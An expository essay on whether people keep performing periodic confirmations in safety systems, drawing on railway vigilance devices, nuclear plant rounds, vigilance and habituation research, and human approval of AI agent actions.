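# Whether people keep performing periodic confirmations in automated safety systems

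## What a periodic confirmation is and the ways it can fail

A periodic confirmation is an action that a person must repeat at intervals to show either that a system may continue or that somebody has made a check. Train drivers on some railways must answer a signal in the cab every minute or so. Operators at nuclear power plants walk a set round on each shift and sign a log sheet for the areas they inspected. In both cases the machinery can run for long stretches untouched, and the confirmation is meant to ensure that a person is still monitoring it. The same arrangement is an obvious option for AI systems that run unattended for days or weeks. Its usefulness depends on whether people keep giving the confirmations over months and years, and on whether a confirmation remains evidence that somebody is paying attention. These two conditions are easy to confuse.

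A periodic confirmation has four parts: an interval, a prompt, a response, and a default on silence, which is what the system does when no response comes. The alerter, a safety device in American locomotive cabs, has all four. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015), a timing cycle runs whenever the engineer leaves the controls alone, and an alarm sounds when the cycle runs out. Moving a control or pressing a reset button restarts the cycle. If the engineer does neither, the device cuts the power and brakes the train to a stop. Nobody sees this default working on an ordinary day, so the *Alerters* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires a test before departure in which the crew lets the cycle expire and the brakes come on.

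In some schemes, a missed confirmation has no serious automatic consequence. If a nuclear plant operator skips a round, the reactor keeps running, and the missed round appears as a blank line on a sheet that a supervisor may or may not read.

### Neighbouring devices

Other safeguards resemble a periodic confirmation but fail differently. The operator must hold a dead-man's control continuously, and the machine stops on release. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983) remark in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, a study of the SIFA device on German locomotives, that a dead body or any sufficiently heavy object could hold down the traditional handle. The SIFA is a vigilance device, which requires a fresh response at intervals, so a weight on the pedal no longer satisfies it.

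An interlock does not require anyone to act at regular intervals. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the final draft of the international standard on the subject, defines it as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is open. An interlock on a metal press, for example, keeps it from starting while its cage door is open. As long as the door stays shut, the press can run all night with nobody in the building.

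An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action that an AI agent proposes. In the manual mode of Claude Code, a programming agent, a prompt appears before most file edits, shell commands and network access, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Unlike periodic confirmations, these prompts are triggered by actions rather than by elapsed time, so an agent can spend six hours on permitted actions without a prompt, even if its user has left. The user can also switch to a supported mode with far fewer prompts, without tampering with the software. The similarity that matters most here is that both approval prompts and periodic confirmations require a person to give the same short answer again and again, almost always when nothing is wrong.

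### Four failures

In a hypothetical small plant that stores liquefied gas, one operator works in the control room at night. Every hour, on the hour, a lamp lights above a button. The operator has to read the pressure gauges on four tanks and press the button if all four are in range. If the operator doesn't press it within ten minutes, the controller closes the inlet valves. Twice a night the operator also walks the tank yard to look for leaks, and signs a log sheet for each walk.

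An *omission* is a required confirmation or check that the person does not perform. If nobody presses the button at three in the morning, the system handles the omission well by closing the valves at ten past three. But the controller has no information on why nobody pressed it. The operator may have collapsed, or may be in the toilet while all four tanks are fine. In the second case, the plant has had a false stop, which is a shutdown from a missed confirmation when nothing was wrong.

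A skipped yard walk is harder to catch, because no timer runs on it. Airline checklists have the same weakness. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports on 60 ordinary flights that Berman watched from the spare cockpit seat. He noted 194 deviations from prescribed checklist use, most of them minor, and only 28 were caught and corrected.

Next, suppose the operator presses at four o'clock, on time, without having looked at a gauge. This is *confirmation without attention*, a correct response given without attending to what it should confirm. *Preventing Rote Callouts*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board, collects fatal and near-fatal aviation cases. In Madrid in 2008, the first officer of an MD-82 called out the proper flap setting for take-off when the flaps were retracted, and the aircraft crashed. In Jackson Hole in 2010, the captain of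 a Boeing 757 called "deployed" after landing although the speedbrakes had not come out, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. To a listener, both crews would have seemed to be following procedure. This failure is not rare compared with omission. Dismukes and Berman counted 43 checklist answers in which the pilot did not look first or gave the wrong state of the item, against 42 cases of items left out, cut short or misworded.

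*Defeating* means disabling, bypassing or deceiving a safety device so that it no longer constrains the user. The operator at the gas plant might wire a relay from the lamp to the button, so that each prompt triggers a response automatically. Under the ISO draft, defeat includes any reasonably foreseeable action of this kind, done by hand or with readily available objects such as coins, keys, adhesive tape, string or wire.

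A device can also stop checking the user without anyone intending it. Forty Union Pacific locomotives left the factory with an automatic horn sequencer, which sounds the long-long-short-long pattern for level crossings. It was wired so that every blast reset the alerter. After a head-on collision at Hoxie, Arkansas, killed two crew members in 2014, investigators found that the sequencer had been cycling for about four minutes until shortly before the impact. The Federal Railroad Administration could not determine whether a working alerter would have prevented the crash, and did not rule out that the engineer was also resetting it by hand. Its tests of a sister locomotive did establish that every blast reset the alerter, even though only the first came from a person.

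Last, the operator signs for the two o'clock yard walk without leaving the chair. This is a *false record*, a written confirmation of something that did not happen. The clearest real example is in *Falsification of Plant Records* (1992), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 1992, a shift superintendent at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire compared an operator's log with the computer records of the plant's card-key doors and found that the operator had written "SAT", for satisfactory, against areas he had not entered.

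The NRC then had its inspectors check how plants across the industry verified their records, and NRC's *Verification of Plant Records* (1993) reports at least one discrepancy between door records and logs at about 30 sites. Not every log entry that conflicted with the door records was a lie. Some operators took their signature to mean only that somebody had done the round. At one facility, management found that operators could not reasonably finish the rounds in the time allowed, partly because of how often they had to put on and take off protective clothing. Operators in that position have to either leave a gap in the log or record a check they did not make, and the gap is easier to notice.

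The gas plant's equipment detects only one of the four failures, the missed press. The other three leave the same record as a proper check, either a press on time or a signature in the box. Managers who discipline operators for missed presses may well bring the count down, but it would fall just as far if the operators started pressing without looking or bought a relay to press for them.

### A shift, some months, some years

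Reliability over an hour is weak evidence of reliability over a year. Three periods need to be considered separately because different things go wrong in each.

People tire within a single shift and check less thoroughly. Several nuclear licensees told the NRC that when a shift included more than one round, the first was generally rigorous and the second much less formal. Rest, a shorter watch or a change of task might help, and the next shift starts fresh.

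Over months the response becomes a habit, and sleep does not undo it. Peter and colleagues interviewed about 50 German train drivers, who said they operated the SIFA "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it was "second nature" after several months. The interviews were open and unstandardised, and the drivers regarded the subject as a professional taboo, so their answers cannot establish exactly how long the habit takes to form. They do suggest that it forms early in a driver's working life. If so, an afternoon's trial with people new to the device tests a stage that regular users soon pass.

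A confirmation scheme can decay over the years even if every individual in it behaves as before, because the people, the rules and the equipment around the device change. The staff who walk the rounds turn over, so the NRC recommended that plants consider repeating the training on what a signature means. The Union Pacific locomotives were more than 20 years old when the wiring fault was discovered. Federal rules by then prohibited automatic resets on new locomotives, but would not apply to freight locomotives of that age until 2017.

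### Why response rates are not enough

The easiest figure to get from a confirmation scheme is the response rate, the share of prompts that somebody answers. It shows whether answers keep coming, but it is nearly useless for judging whether anyone is paying attention. Some arithmetic on the gas plant shows why.

Suppose an operator is prompted every hour, or 8,760 times a year, to confirm that a tank is in range, and the tank is out of range at four of those checks. If *p* is the share of checks at which something is wrong, and *d* is the chance that the operator notices, then the share of prompts that get an "all is well" press is 1 − *pd*. An operator who notices every problem (*d* = 1) withholds four presses and ends the year at 99.95%, while one who never looks (*d* = 0) ends it at 100%. The inattentive operator therefore has the higher rate, by about 0.05 percentage points, and a handful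 of presses missed for innocent reasons would hide even that difference. Only four of the year's checks provide any evidence about *d*, which is the quantity of interest.

Peter and colleagues found that emergency braking triggered by a missed response was extremely rare in service on German railways, but drivers described drowsiness as fairly frequent. The low number of brakings alone would have suggested that drivers were alert.

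A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without checking. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may, but Anthropic also acknowledges that nearly all the commands are probably safe, in which case a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

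Better evidence has to come from something other than the number of answers. Reaction times are the easiest to collect because the device can log them. A press that always follows the lamp by exactly the same fraction of a second suggests that a relay is answering, and lengthening delays may be a sign of drowsiness. But reaction times can be measured only when people wait for the lamp. Most of the German drivers released the pedal on their own every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp was due, so there were no reaction times to log.

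Physiological recordings measure the operator's state more directly. Peter and colleagues put subjects in a dark, silent chamber with a SIFA pedal and recorded their brain activity by EEG (electrodes on the scalp). One subject's EEG indicated deep drowsiness down to light sleep, while the pedal record showed a steady rhythm and no warnings. The EEG also showed a short burst of arousal around each release, so a release was evidence that the subject was awake at that moment, but very weak evidence that they were awake before or after it. The subjects had their eyes closed and no train to drive, and the paper presents sample recordings without counting how often this happened. It therefore shows that people can keep responding while drowsy or lightly asleep, but not how often they do so in service. EEG also measures arousal, not attention to the task, so it would not detect an operator who was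 wide awake but thinking about something else.

A planted test, which puts a known fault among the routine items, measures *d* directly. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, swapping one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the drop is a comparison between different people. The exact figure may not carry over to ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual review with its automated check. Unlike the 97% figure, though, it does measure noticing.

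The natural way to check signed records is to compare them with a log that another device keeps for its own purposes, such as the door computer's log at Seabrook. The NRC warned against comparing plants on this evidence because they differed in how many areas had card-key doors and in how many entries each licensee sampled. The count of thirty sites with at least one discrepancy therefore does not give a rate of falsification. Door records also fail to detect someone who swipes in and leaves without doing the check. Watching people at work can catch some of this, but Dismukes and Berman acknowledged its limits. From the spare seat, Berman could see which way a pilot's head was turned but not what the pilot was looking at.

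## Why attention to a repeated prompt declines

In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and motivated. But the longer they watched the screen, the more often they overlooked a submarine's blip, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the task in a laboratory. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second and occasionally skipped a step, and the observer had to report each skip. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one step in a hundred.

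Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments also found that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a pattern psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. At least half of the loss usually comes within the first 15 minutes.

The decline also reverses quickly. A half-hour break restored Mackworth's observers completely. In another condition, waiting for a telephone message lowered performance, but it rose sharply when the message came after an hour and urged the observer to try harder. Telling observers to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone" had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a historical review, reports that feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline. Many confirmation schemes give no such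 feedback, so an operator who presses the button without reading the gauges will usually never learn whether a gauge was out of range.

Researchers disagree about whether the decrement matters outside the laboratory. The psychologist Hancock has argued that experimenters create it by making people keep watch for no purpose. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) respond that similar declines appear in studies of automated driving and military surveillance. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall over time, and they caution that the familiar curve of declining performance is a group average that few individuals follow closely.

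### Seeing less, reporting less, or not looking

An observer may perceive a signal but not report it. In signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, every event leaves an impression of some strength, and the observer reports a signal if the impression exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Signals leave stronger impressions on average than other events. Sensitivity, or d′, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation.

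Suppose d′ is 2, the impressions follow a normal distribution, and the criterion lies halfway between the averages. The observer then catches 84% of signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of other events. If the criterion moves up to the average signal, the observer catches only 50% and raises false alarms on about 2%, although the signals are as visible as before. An observer who has learned that signals are rare has good reason to use the stricter criterion. With one signal per hundred events, the looser criterion would produce 84 correct reports and about 1,570 false ones over 10,000 events, while the stricter one would produce 50 correct reports and about 225 false ones.

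This is one explanation for the *low-prevalence effect*, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied the effect in visual search. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which observers saw a row of six disks every two seconds and looked for one slightly larger than the rest. A larger disk appeared on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the condition. Correct reports and false alarms both rose as targets became more common. Faults at the gas plant are more than forty times rarer than targets in the 2% condition. We can't estimate from this experiment how many faults the operator would miss, but it gives no reason to expect the number to be low.

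Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about which change produces the vigilance decrement. That year Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to favour sensitivity, which declined with an average effect size of 0.71 across 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Newer work gives that explanation less support. One study reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention, but later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

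Observers who are daydreaming or looking elsewhere make neither correct reports nor false alarms, so their totals are easy to mistake for those of someone who has become very cautious about reporting. The difference matters at the gas plant because a rule that makes it easy to raise a doubt may stop an operator from confirming a doubtful reading, but it won't help an operator who never looked at the gauge.

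### How a prompt differs from a faint signal

The signals in classic vigilance experiments are faint, brief and irregular. A confirmation prompt is easier to detect because it is usually conspicuous and regular, and it stays on until somebody answers. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that stronger and longer signals improve performance and keep it steadier, that people respond faster and more accurately to signals at regular intervals, and that sound and light together work better than either alone. Broadbent, reviewing the field in *Decision and Stress*, concluded that detection does not decline when signals stay on.

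The vigilance decrement therefore gives little reason to expect people to miss the prompt. It applies much better to the check that the prompt is supposed to trigger. For example, a pressure gauge slightly out of range triggers no alert and looks much like one in range.

Reading the gauges depends on what Hemmerich and colleagues call *executive vigilance*, the ability to watch for a rare signal and decide whether it is present. Pressing the button depends on what they call *arousal vigilance*, the ability to keep responding quickly to a stimulus that always calls for a response. In a standard test of arousal vigilance, a countdown appears at varying intervals and the person stops it by pressing any key. People become slower and more erratic at this over time, and researchers conventionally count a response that takes half a second or more as a lapse. The gas plant's button allows ten minutes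 for a response, so it would record even a very long lapse by this standard as a press on time.

In one early experiment in Klein and Feltmate's review, participants pressed a button whenever a light flashed while also monitoring a clock for double steps. Over the session they became slower to answer the light and missed more double steps. A 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. On average, participants did best on the clock task when they were answering the light quickly. The speed of an easy response can therefore indicate how well someone is doing a harder task at the same time, at least if they can't anticipate the prompt the way most of the German train drivers did.

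When events come at fixed intervals, observers can rest between them because they know when they will next need to look. In experiments by Scerbo and colleagues, irregular timing removed those rests and made performance worse. This predictability makes an hourly prompt easy to answer, but also easy to forget about between hours.

### Exhaustion or boredom

Researchers still disagree about why vigilance declines. According to overload theories, watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. The evidence for this is that performance falls more steeply when the task is more demanding or the person is short of sleep. According to underload theories, the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so they do it mindlessly or their thoughts drift elsewhere. In support of these theories, Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments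 in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, reported more off-task thoughts as a session went on, and improved when the task became more varied.

Mackworth's half-hour break would relieve both exhaustion and boredom, so it cannot show which of them causes the decline. The effect of his telephone call is harder to explain by exhaustion alone. The message did not replenish anything, yet performance rose immediately, so the observers must have had some capacity left. The overload view could still hold if people keep a reserve and draw on it when they see a reason to. One recent proposal is that this reserve is glycogen, a store of energy in certain brain cells, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider its causal role unproven.

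Other theories are meant to explain both sets of findings. According to the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default and total attentional resources stay constant, but the control that keeps them on the task weakens with time. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually and unconsciously weigh the benefit of carrying on against that of doing something else. A simpler proposal is that people perform best at a moderate level of demand. One experiment found a clear decline in performance at low and high loads and none at moderate loads, but this result has not always replicated.

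The two original accounts, exhaustion and boredom, both suggest that people will keep responding to a prompt that is loud, regular and easy to answer. Pressing a button once an hour isn't tiring, and a bored person can do it while thinking about something else. The accounts disagree about whether people will keep checking properly before they press it. If exhaustion is the problem, an hourly look at four gauges should hold up well unless the operator is short of sleep or the gauges are hard to read, and making the check easier should help. If boredom is the problem, the operator's attention will wander because the job demands so little, and simplifying the check further may make matters worse. The evidence for boredom seems more relevant to such an easy task. A harder check isn't always better, though, because Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low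 level, beyond which performance got worse again.

### Habituation over days and weeks

A decline that disappears after half an hour's rest cannot by itself explain why people stop attending to a prompt over several months. A better candidate is *habituation*, a weakening response to a stimulus that recurs without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory in which the brain forms a model of a stimulus at the first encounter, automatically compares later stimuli with it, and responds less the more closely they match.

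They studied computer security warnings, which people see often and usually dismiss without harm. Earlier experiments had studied these warnings within single sessions. In one that they summarise, participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. Single-session experiments can show how fast attention can fall, but not whether it recovers by the next morning.

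Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people, aged 19 to 29, on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day the participants saw 40 different warnings four times each and rated how severe each one was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied between four designs, one with an added symbol, one with a red background, and two with animation. The experiment extended to a full working week the earlier research in *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) on how the brain habituates to repeated warnings. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness.

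Activity in the visual processing areas fell with each repetition during a session, and activity in the insula, a region deeper in the brain, fell from day to day. People's eyes came to rest on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight, and by the fifth day the recovery was no longer significant in nearly every brain area that had shown it. People habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed their appearance.

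Brain activity and eye movements do not directly measure behaviour. A person might only glance at a familiar warning and still respond correctly because they recognise it. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a field experiment over 15 weekdays, in which students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store displayed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time. Students had to pass a quiz on the four permissions, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

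The analysis covered 102 students, who saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% by the end of the third week. The rate fell to 55% among the 55 students whose warning always looked the same, and to 76% among the 47 whose warning kept changing between 16 designs.

In the fitted model, the log-odds that a typical student with the unchanging design rejects a risky app are about 2.08 − 0.027*n*, where *n* is the number of warnings seen so far. The probability of rejection falls from 89% at the beginning to 54% after 71 warnings, the average total for the three weeks. Each warning lowered that probability by less than one percentage point, a change that neither the student nor a supervisor would notice from one day to the next.

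A break of a day or more raised the log-odds by 0.787, about as much as 29 warnings had lowered them. This estimate is uncertain. It passes the usual 5% threshold on the one-sided test the researchers used, but would narrowly miss it on a two-sided test. Even with every night and weekend off, the students rejected far fewer risky apps at the end than at the beginning.

Another possible explanation is that students reasonably concluded the warnings were empty, because none of them came to harm from installing a risky app. Vance and colleagues respond that this was equally true of both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher in the group that saw the changing design. A difference in experience of harm therefore can't explain the 21-point gap between the groups. But adherence also fell by 11 points in the changing-design group, and habituation or a justified loss of respect for the warning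 could explain that drop. The rarity of risky permissions is an unlikely cause, because 37% of the warnings contained one.

Changing the design helped because the warning itself contained the information the students needed. A lamp at the gas plant contains none of the information the operator needs. If it flashed in a new colour every night, the operator might well pay more attention to the lamp but no more to the gauges.

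Habituation can also carry over from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications spread to security warnings, even though people can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different or require a different action reduced the effect. Operators in a control room full of similar lamps may therefore already be partly habituated to a new confirmation prompt on the day it is introduced.

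### Trust in a system that works

Unlike habituation to a prompt, *automation complacency* comes from experience with the system behind it. People check an automated system less because it has usually worked. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. They varied the reliability of an automated system and measured how well people detected its failures. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the system's reliability varied. Complacency impaired detection when participants had other work to do at the same time.

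This result seems at odds with Mackworth's, whose observers also declined when watching was their only task. It suggests that a dedicated monitor can do well under some conditions, though experimental sessions can't show whether the same person would do well for a year. It also makes complacency seem less like laziness. If the gas plant's operator has a delivery to book in or a report to finish, each check takes time from work with a visible result, and the better the plant runs, the less likely a check is to find a problem that justifies that time.

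### The practised response

Repetition also produces *automaticity*, in which a practised response needs little thought. This usually counts as an advantage. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1981 experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which participants practised a detection task over several hundred trials until they could do it automatically. They then performed it steadily throughout a vigilance session, while performance declined on tasks that still required deliberate effort. The chapter concludes that proper training might help people cope with demanding watches.

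For a periodic confirmation, the benefit depends on which part of the job becomes automatic. Fisk and Schneider's participants had practised the detection itself. The operator at the gas plant will press the button several hundred times within a couple of months but will see a tank out of range only a few times a year. That is enough practice to make pressing automatic, but almost no practice at recognising a fault. If anything, the operator is learning to press in response to four normal gauges, with very few chances to learn to hold back.

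## Train drivers who answer the prompt without attending to it

A German train driver who releases the SIFA pedal every 15 seconds does so 1,920 times in eight hours at the controls, and 384,000 times in a year of 200 such shifts. Few people get so much practice at responding to a safety device, so if practice can lead people to respond without paying attention, it should happen among train drivers.

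Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) suspected that train drivers, after years of operating a vigilance device as a "secondary task", might learn to do it correctly even when they were too drowsy to drive well. They could not test this from the pedal record alone, so in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* they compared it with recordings of brain activity and eye movements. Their early results indicated that drivers develop their own rhythm for operating the device, which works even at low levels of vigilance. Most of these researchers also wrote the 1983 paper by Peter and colleagues, so the two publications are stages of one project and do not confirm each other independently.

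### What the SIFA can detect

The driver holds down a foot pedal, or one of several levers and buttons around the cab. After 30 seconds, a lamp lights. If the driver still hasn't let go, a horn sounds at 32.5 seconds and the train brakes to a stop at 35 seconds. Letting go at any point before the train brakes starts a new cycle, whether or not the lamp has lit. Letting go for more than five seconds also triggers the emergency brake.

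The SIFA works well when a driver collapses. If the driver's foot slides off the pedal, the brakes come on after five seconds. If the foot stays on the pedal, the brakes come on within 35 seconds, in which time a train at 120 km/h travels about 1.2 km. Peter and colleagues had no doubt that the SIFA monitors whether a driver is physically present and capable of simple movements.

They doubted that the device monitors alertness, which the German railway also expected it to do. A driver who is not alert enough to notice something unexpected on the track could still respond to an unmistakable lamp and horn.

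### Drowsy drivers on the line

The researchers interviewed roughly 50 drivers, who ranked shift work as their main source of stress, closely followed by monotony. All of them found it particularly strenuous to drive long-distance trains at constant high speed through the night. They said deep sleep was rare, but some described drivers who had their eyes closed, were snoring or let their heads drop, and who still worked the pedal a few times before the horn first sounded.

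These anecdotes can't show how often drivers answer the prompt without attending to it. But they are hard to dismiss, because drivers who regarded the subject as taboo had more reason to keep such stories to themselves than to invent them.

The researchers also watched drivers at work and recorded their use of the pedal over long periods. Drivers usually released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, and this rhythm stayed fairly stable even while they were concentrating on driving, so a steady rhythm isn't a symptom of drowsiness. But a drowsy driver can produce the same rhythm as an attentive one, and the device responds only to that rhythm.

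In the interviews, drivers said that most of the rare emergency brakings triggered by the SIFA happened during slow driving and shunting, when the manoeuvres made it harder to attend to the pedal. If they are right, the typical driver who missed the prompt was awake and busy, and the stop was a false alarm. There were fewer stops on the long, fast night runs, where drivers most often felt drowsy.

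Peter and colleagues could not record brain activity in a moving locomotive, partly for technical reasons and partly because the railway authorities gave them little support, so they used cars. Participants drove at night on monotonous roads while operating a simulated SIFA, and the researchers recorded their EEG and blink duration. Both measures showed periods of lowered vigilance. A camera and an accompanying experimenter also recorded a marked deterioration in the driving. The participants still operated the SIFA satisfactorily, even those with no training on it.

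I find this the most relevant German result on attention, because the participants were doing a real task badly while their confirmations stayed good. The 1983 paper only summarises the car experiments, and doesn't give the number of participants or how much their performance deteriorated.

### Waking up to press

Each laboratory session in the dark, silent chamber lasted 160 minutes. It began with a sham task of telling apart several uneventful video recordings, which brought subjects to a similar level of concentration and began to wear down their vigilance. After that, they had nothing to do but operate the pedal.

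In one published recording, a subject was in light sleep when the lamp came on. The sleep pattern continued through the 2.5 seconds that the lamp was lit and into the start of the horn. The horn then triggered an arousal reaction, a burst of fast brain activity followed by the slower alpha rhythm of relaxed wakefulness, and the subject released the pedal.

In another recording, the same subject released the pedal straight after light sleep, without being prompted by a lamp or horn. The EEG showed nearly the same arousal reaction, beginning shortly before the foot moved. The subject woke just enough to release the pedal and then fell back asleep, often within seconds.

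Peter and colleagues suggested that drivers acquire this reaction by conditioning. The horn is loud and an emergency stop is unpleasant, so drivers learn to avoid both by rousing slightly at regular intervals. If so, this learning makes the device less effective, because the horn can interrupt light sleep but a driver with a well-established rhythm seldom hears it.

The researchers warned that these sample recordings did not yet allow general conclusions. In later experiments under similarly extreme monotony, all twelve experienced train drivers operated the SIFA without major errors, despite large drops in alertness on the EEG. Their heart rates also rose with the arousal, by more than the small movement required. The researchers regarded this rise as an additional strain of the job.

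A further experiment compared twelve train drivers with twelve truck drivers who had never used the device. Nine train drivers and four truck drivers reached light sleep at least once. The train drivers still did better with the pedal, setting off significantly fewer horn warnings relative to how often they fell into light sleep. The truck drivers made all three of the errors that would have stopped a train. When only slightly drowsy, the truck drivers had fewer warnings than the train drivers, but the advantage of training appeared in deeper drowsiness, when the device is most needed.

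Nine professional drivers therefore fell lightly asleep, and the SIFA would not have stopped a train for any of them. The two groups may have differed in more than their experience with the pedal, since years of rail shift work could also affect how easily someone dozes off in the dark. A silent chamber also makes people much sleepier than a cab does. The experiment can't show how often drivers doze in service, but it supports the idea that people learn to keep answering while drowsy, and that a device of this kind becomes a poorer test of alertness the longer someone uses it.

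### A warning at every caution signal

The British Automatic Warning System (AWS) prompts the driver at particular places on the line rather than at timed intervals. As the train passes over a magnet on the approach to a signal, the driver hears a bell or chime if the signal is green and a horn if it is yellow, double yellow or red. The driver must press a button to acknowledge the horn, or the brakes come on automatically. Pressing the button also switches on the sunflower, a visual reminder on the desk that the last warning was a caution.

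On a busy line, AWS requires the same short response again and again, although it is not strictly a periodic confirmation. It also makes answering without attention more dangerous, because when the signal ahead is red, the train should brake, and the driver's press prevents the system from braking automatically.

McLeod, Walker and Mills, in *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 of them (56%) said they had at some time cancelled a warning "automatically". Most of these had done so only a few times, but about 2% of drivers said it happened daily.

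This figure is a share of drivers, not of warnings, so it doesn't mean that drivers cancel half of all warnings without thinking. Drivers may underreport automatic cancellations, because someone who presses without thinking may not notice or remember it. But some may have used "automatically" to describe a quick press made when they already knew what the signal was.

McLeod and colleagues also examined on-train recorder data for 11 horn warnings. In seven cases the driver was already operating the button before the horn started. In the other four the response took 0.60 seconds on average, ranging from 0.49 to 0.89. The researchers took both results as signs of a highly learned or anticipatory response, but cautioned that the sample covered only a specific day, driver and route.

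A driver who presses early has probably seen the magnet on the track, which suggests that the driver was watching the line ahead and perhaps the signal as well. But the recorder cannot distinguish a driver who checked the signal from one who responded only to the magnet and would have pressed whatever the signal showed.

It is also hard to tell from a driver's next action whether they attended to the warning. Three of the 11 cancellations led to braking, while five came just before or during acceleration. McLeod and colleagues judged the acceleration mostly legitimate, because the horn does not always mean the driver should slow down. Railways also use AWS to warn of speed restrictions and some level crossings, with the same horn and sunflower. In the survey, more than three-quarters of drivers had come across a magnet they weren't expecting, and 16% had been confused about what a warning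 meant.

A driver can therefore attend to the horn and still misinterpret it, for example by attributing it to a speed restriction when it referred to a signal. In British incident data from 1996 to 2002, drivers most often passed a signal at danger because they had failed to respond to an earlier caution signal. McLeod and colleagues describe the driver in these cases as cancelling the warning correctly and then misinterpreting the situation. The press looks the same as it does when a driver is inattentive, but misinterpretation is a separate problem and would need a different remedy, such as a distinct sound for each kind of hazard.

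### Acknowledged warnings before accidents

McLeod, Walker and colleagues, in *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, describe two British crashes of this type. Before the one at Purley in 1989, the driver must have cancelled two warnings on the way to a red signal, yet he braked too late and could not understand what had happened. Before the crash at Watford Junction in 1996, the driver acknowledged two warnings but did not brake for the red signal. The railway writer Allen had written that a driver in dense traffic may meet one yellow signal after another and have to cancel a warning at each, so the action may degenerate into a reflex.

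The Italian researchers Pasquini, Rizzo and Save studied a case in which a driver missed a stop signal despite having to acknowledge an audible warning. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) reports their finding that many experienced drivers rested a finger on the acknowledgement button, ready to silence the alert as soon as they heard it. Many pressed the button without looking at the display that explained the signal. The Italian researchers blamed the alerts, which were usually uninformative and inaccurate. On that view, the drivers had correctly learned that most alerts were not useful, and their habit was reasonable except when an alert mattered.

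In a more recent case in Australia, a Queensland Rail train passed a red signal on 10 January 2018 after the driver had acknowledged the AWS warning. The operator's internal investigation concluded that the driver had probably acknowledged the warning unconsciously, and that the train would probably have stopped before the signal or just past it if the driver had braked in response to the warning.

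In its safety finding *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported that the system gave the same alarm for red signals as for every kind of yellow. The bureau found that the potential for habituation, together with the lack of a more urgent alert for red, had made the system less effective.

The driver's press was probably unconscious, but nobody can observe that after the event. The investigators inferred it because the driver acknowledged a warning and did not act on it. A driver who had misread the situation would have left the same evidence.

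Queensland Rail planned to make the sound quieter at green signals and louder at other signals. The ATSB expected little from this, because a louder horn still wouldn't distinguish red from yellow. It had more confidence in the European Train Control System, which calculates the braking a train needs and applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast. The railway would then depend less on drivers' attention, though the system wouldn't make them more attentive.

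### American alerters and the Hoxie collision

Ordinary control movements also reset an American alerter, and they are better evidence of attention than releasing the pedal on a German train. An engineer who has just adjusted the throttle was presumably thinking about the train. But on long stretches of track there may be little to adjust, which leaves the button as the only way to reset the alerter.

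US authorities have long accepted that train engineers can answer the prompt while dozing. In 1997 the Federal Railroad Administration told the National Transportation Safety Board that it had begun research on a modification to prevent this. The contractor then withdrew because it saw no market for the technology once railways had systems that keep trains apart automatically. The Railroad Administration decided to put its resources into those systems and into work on fatigue.

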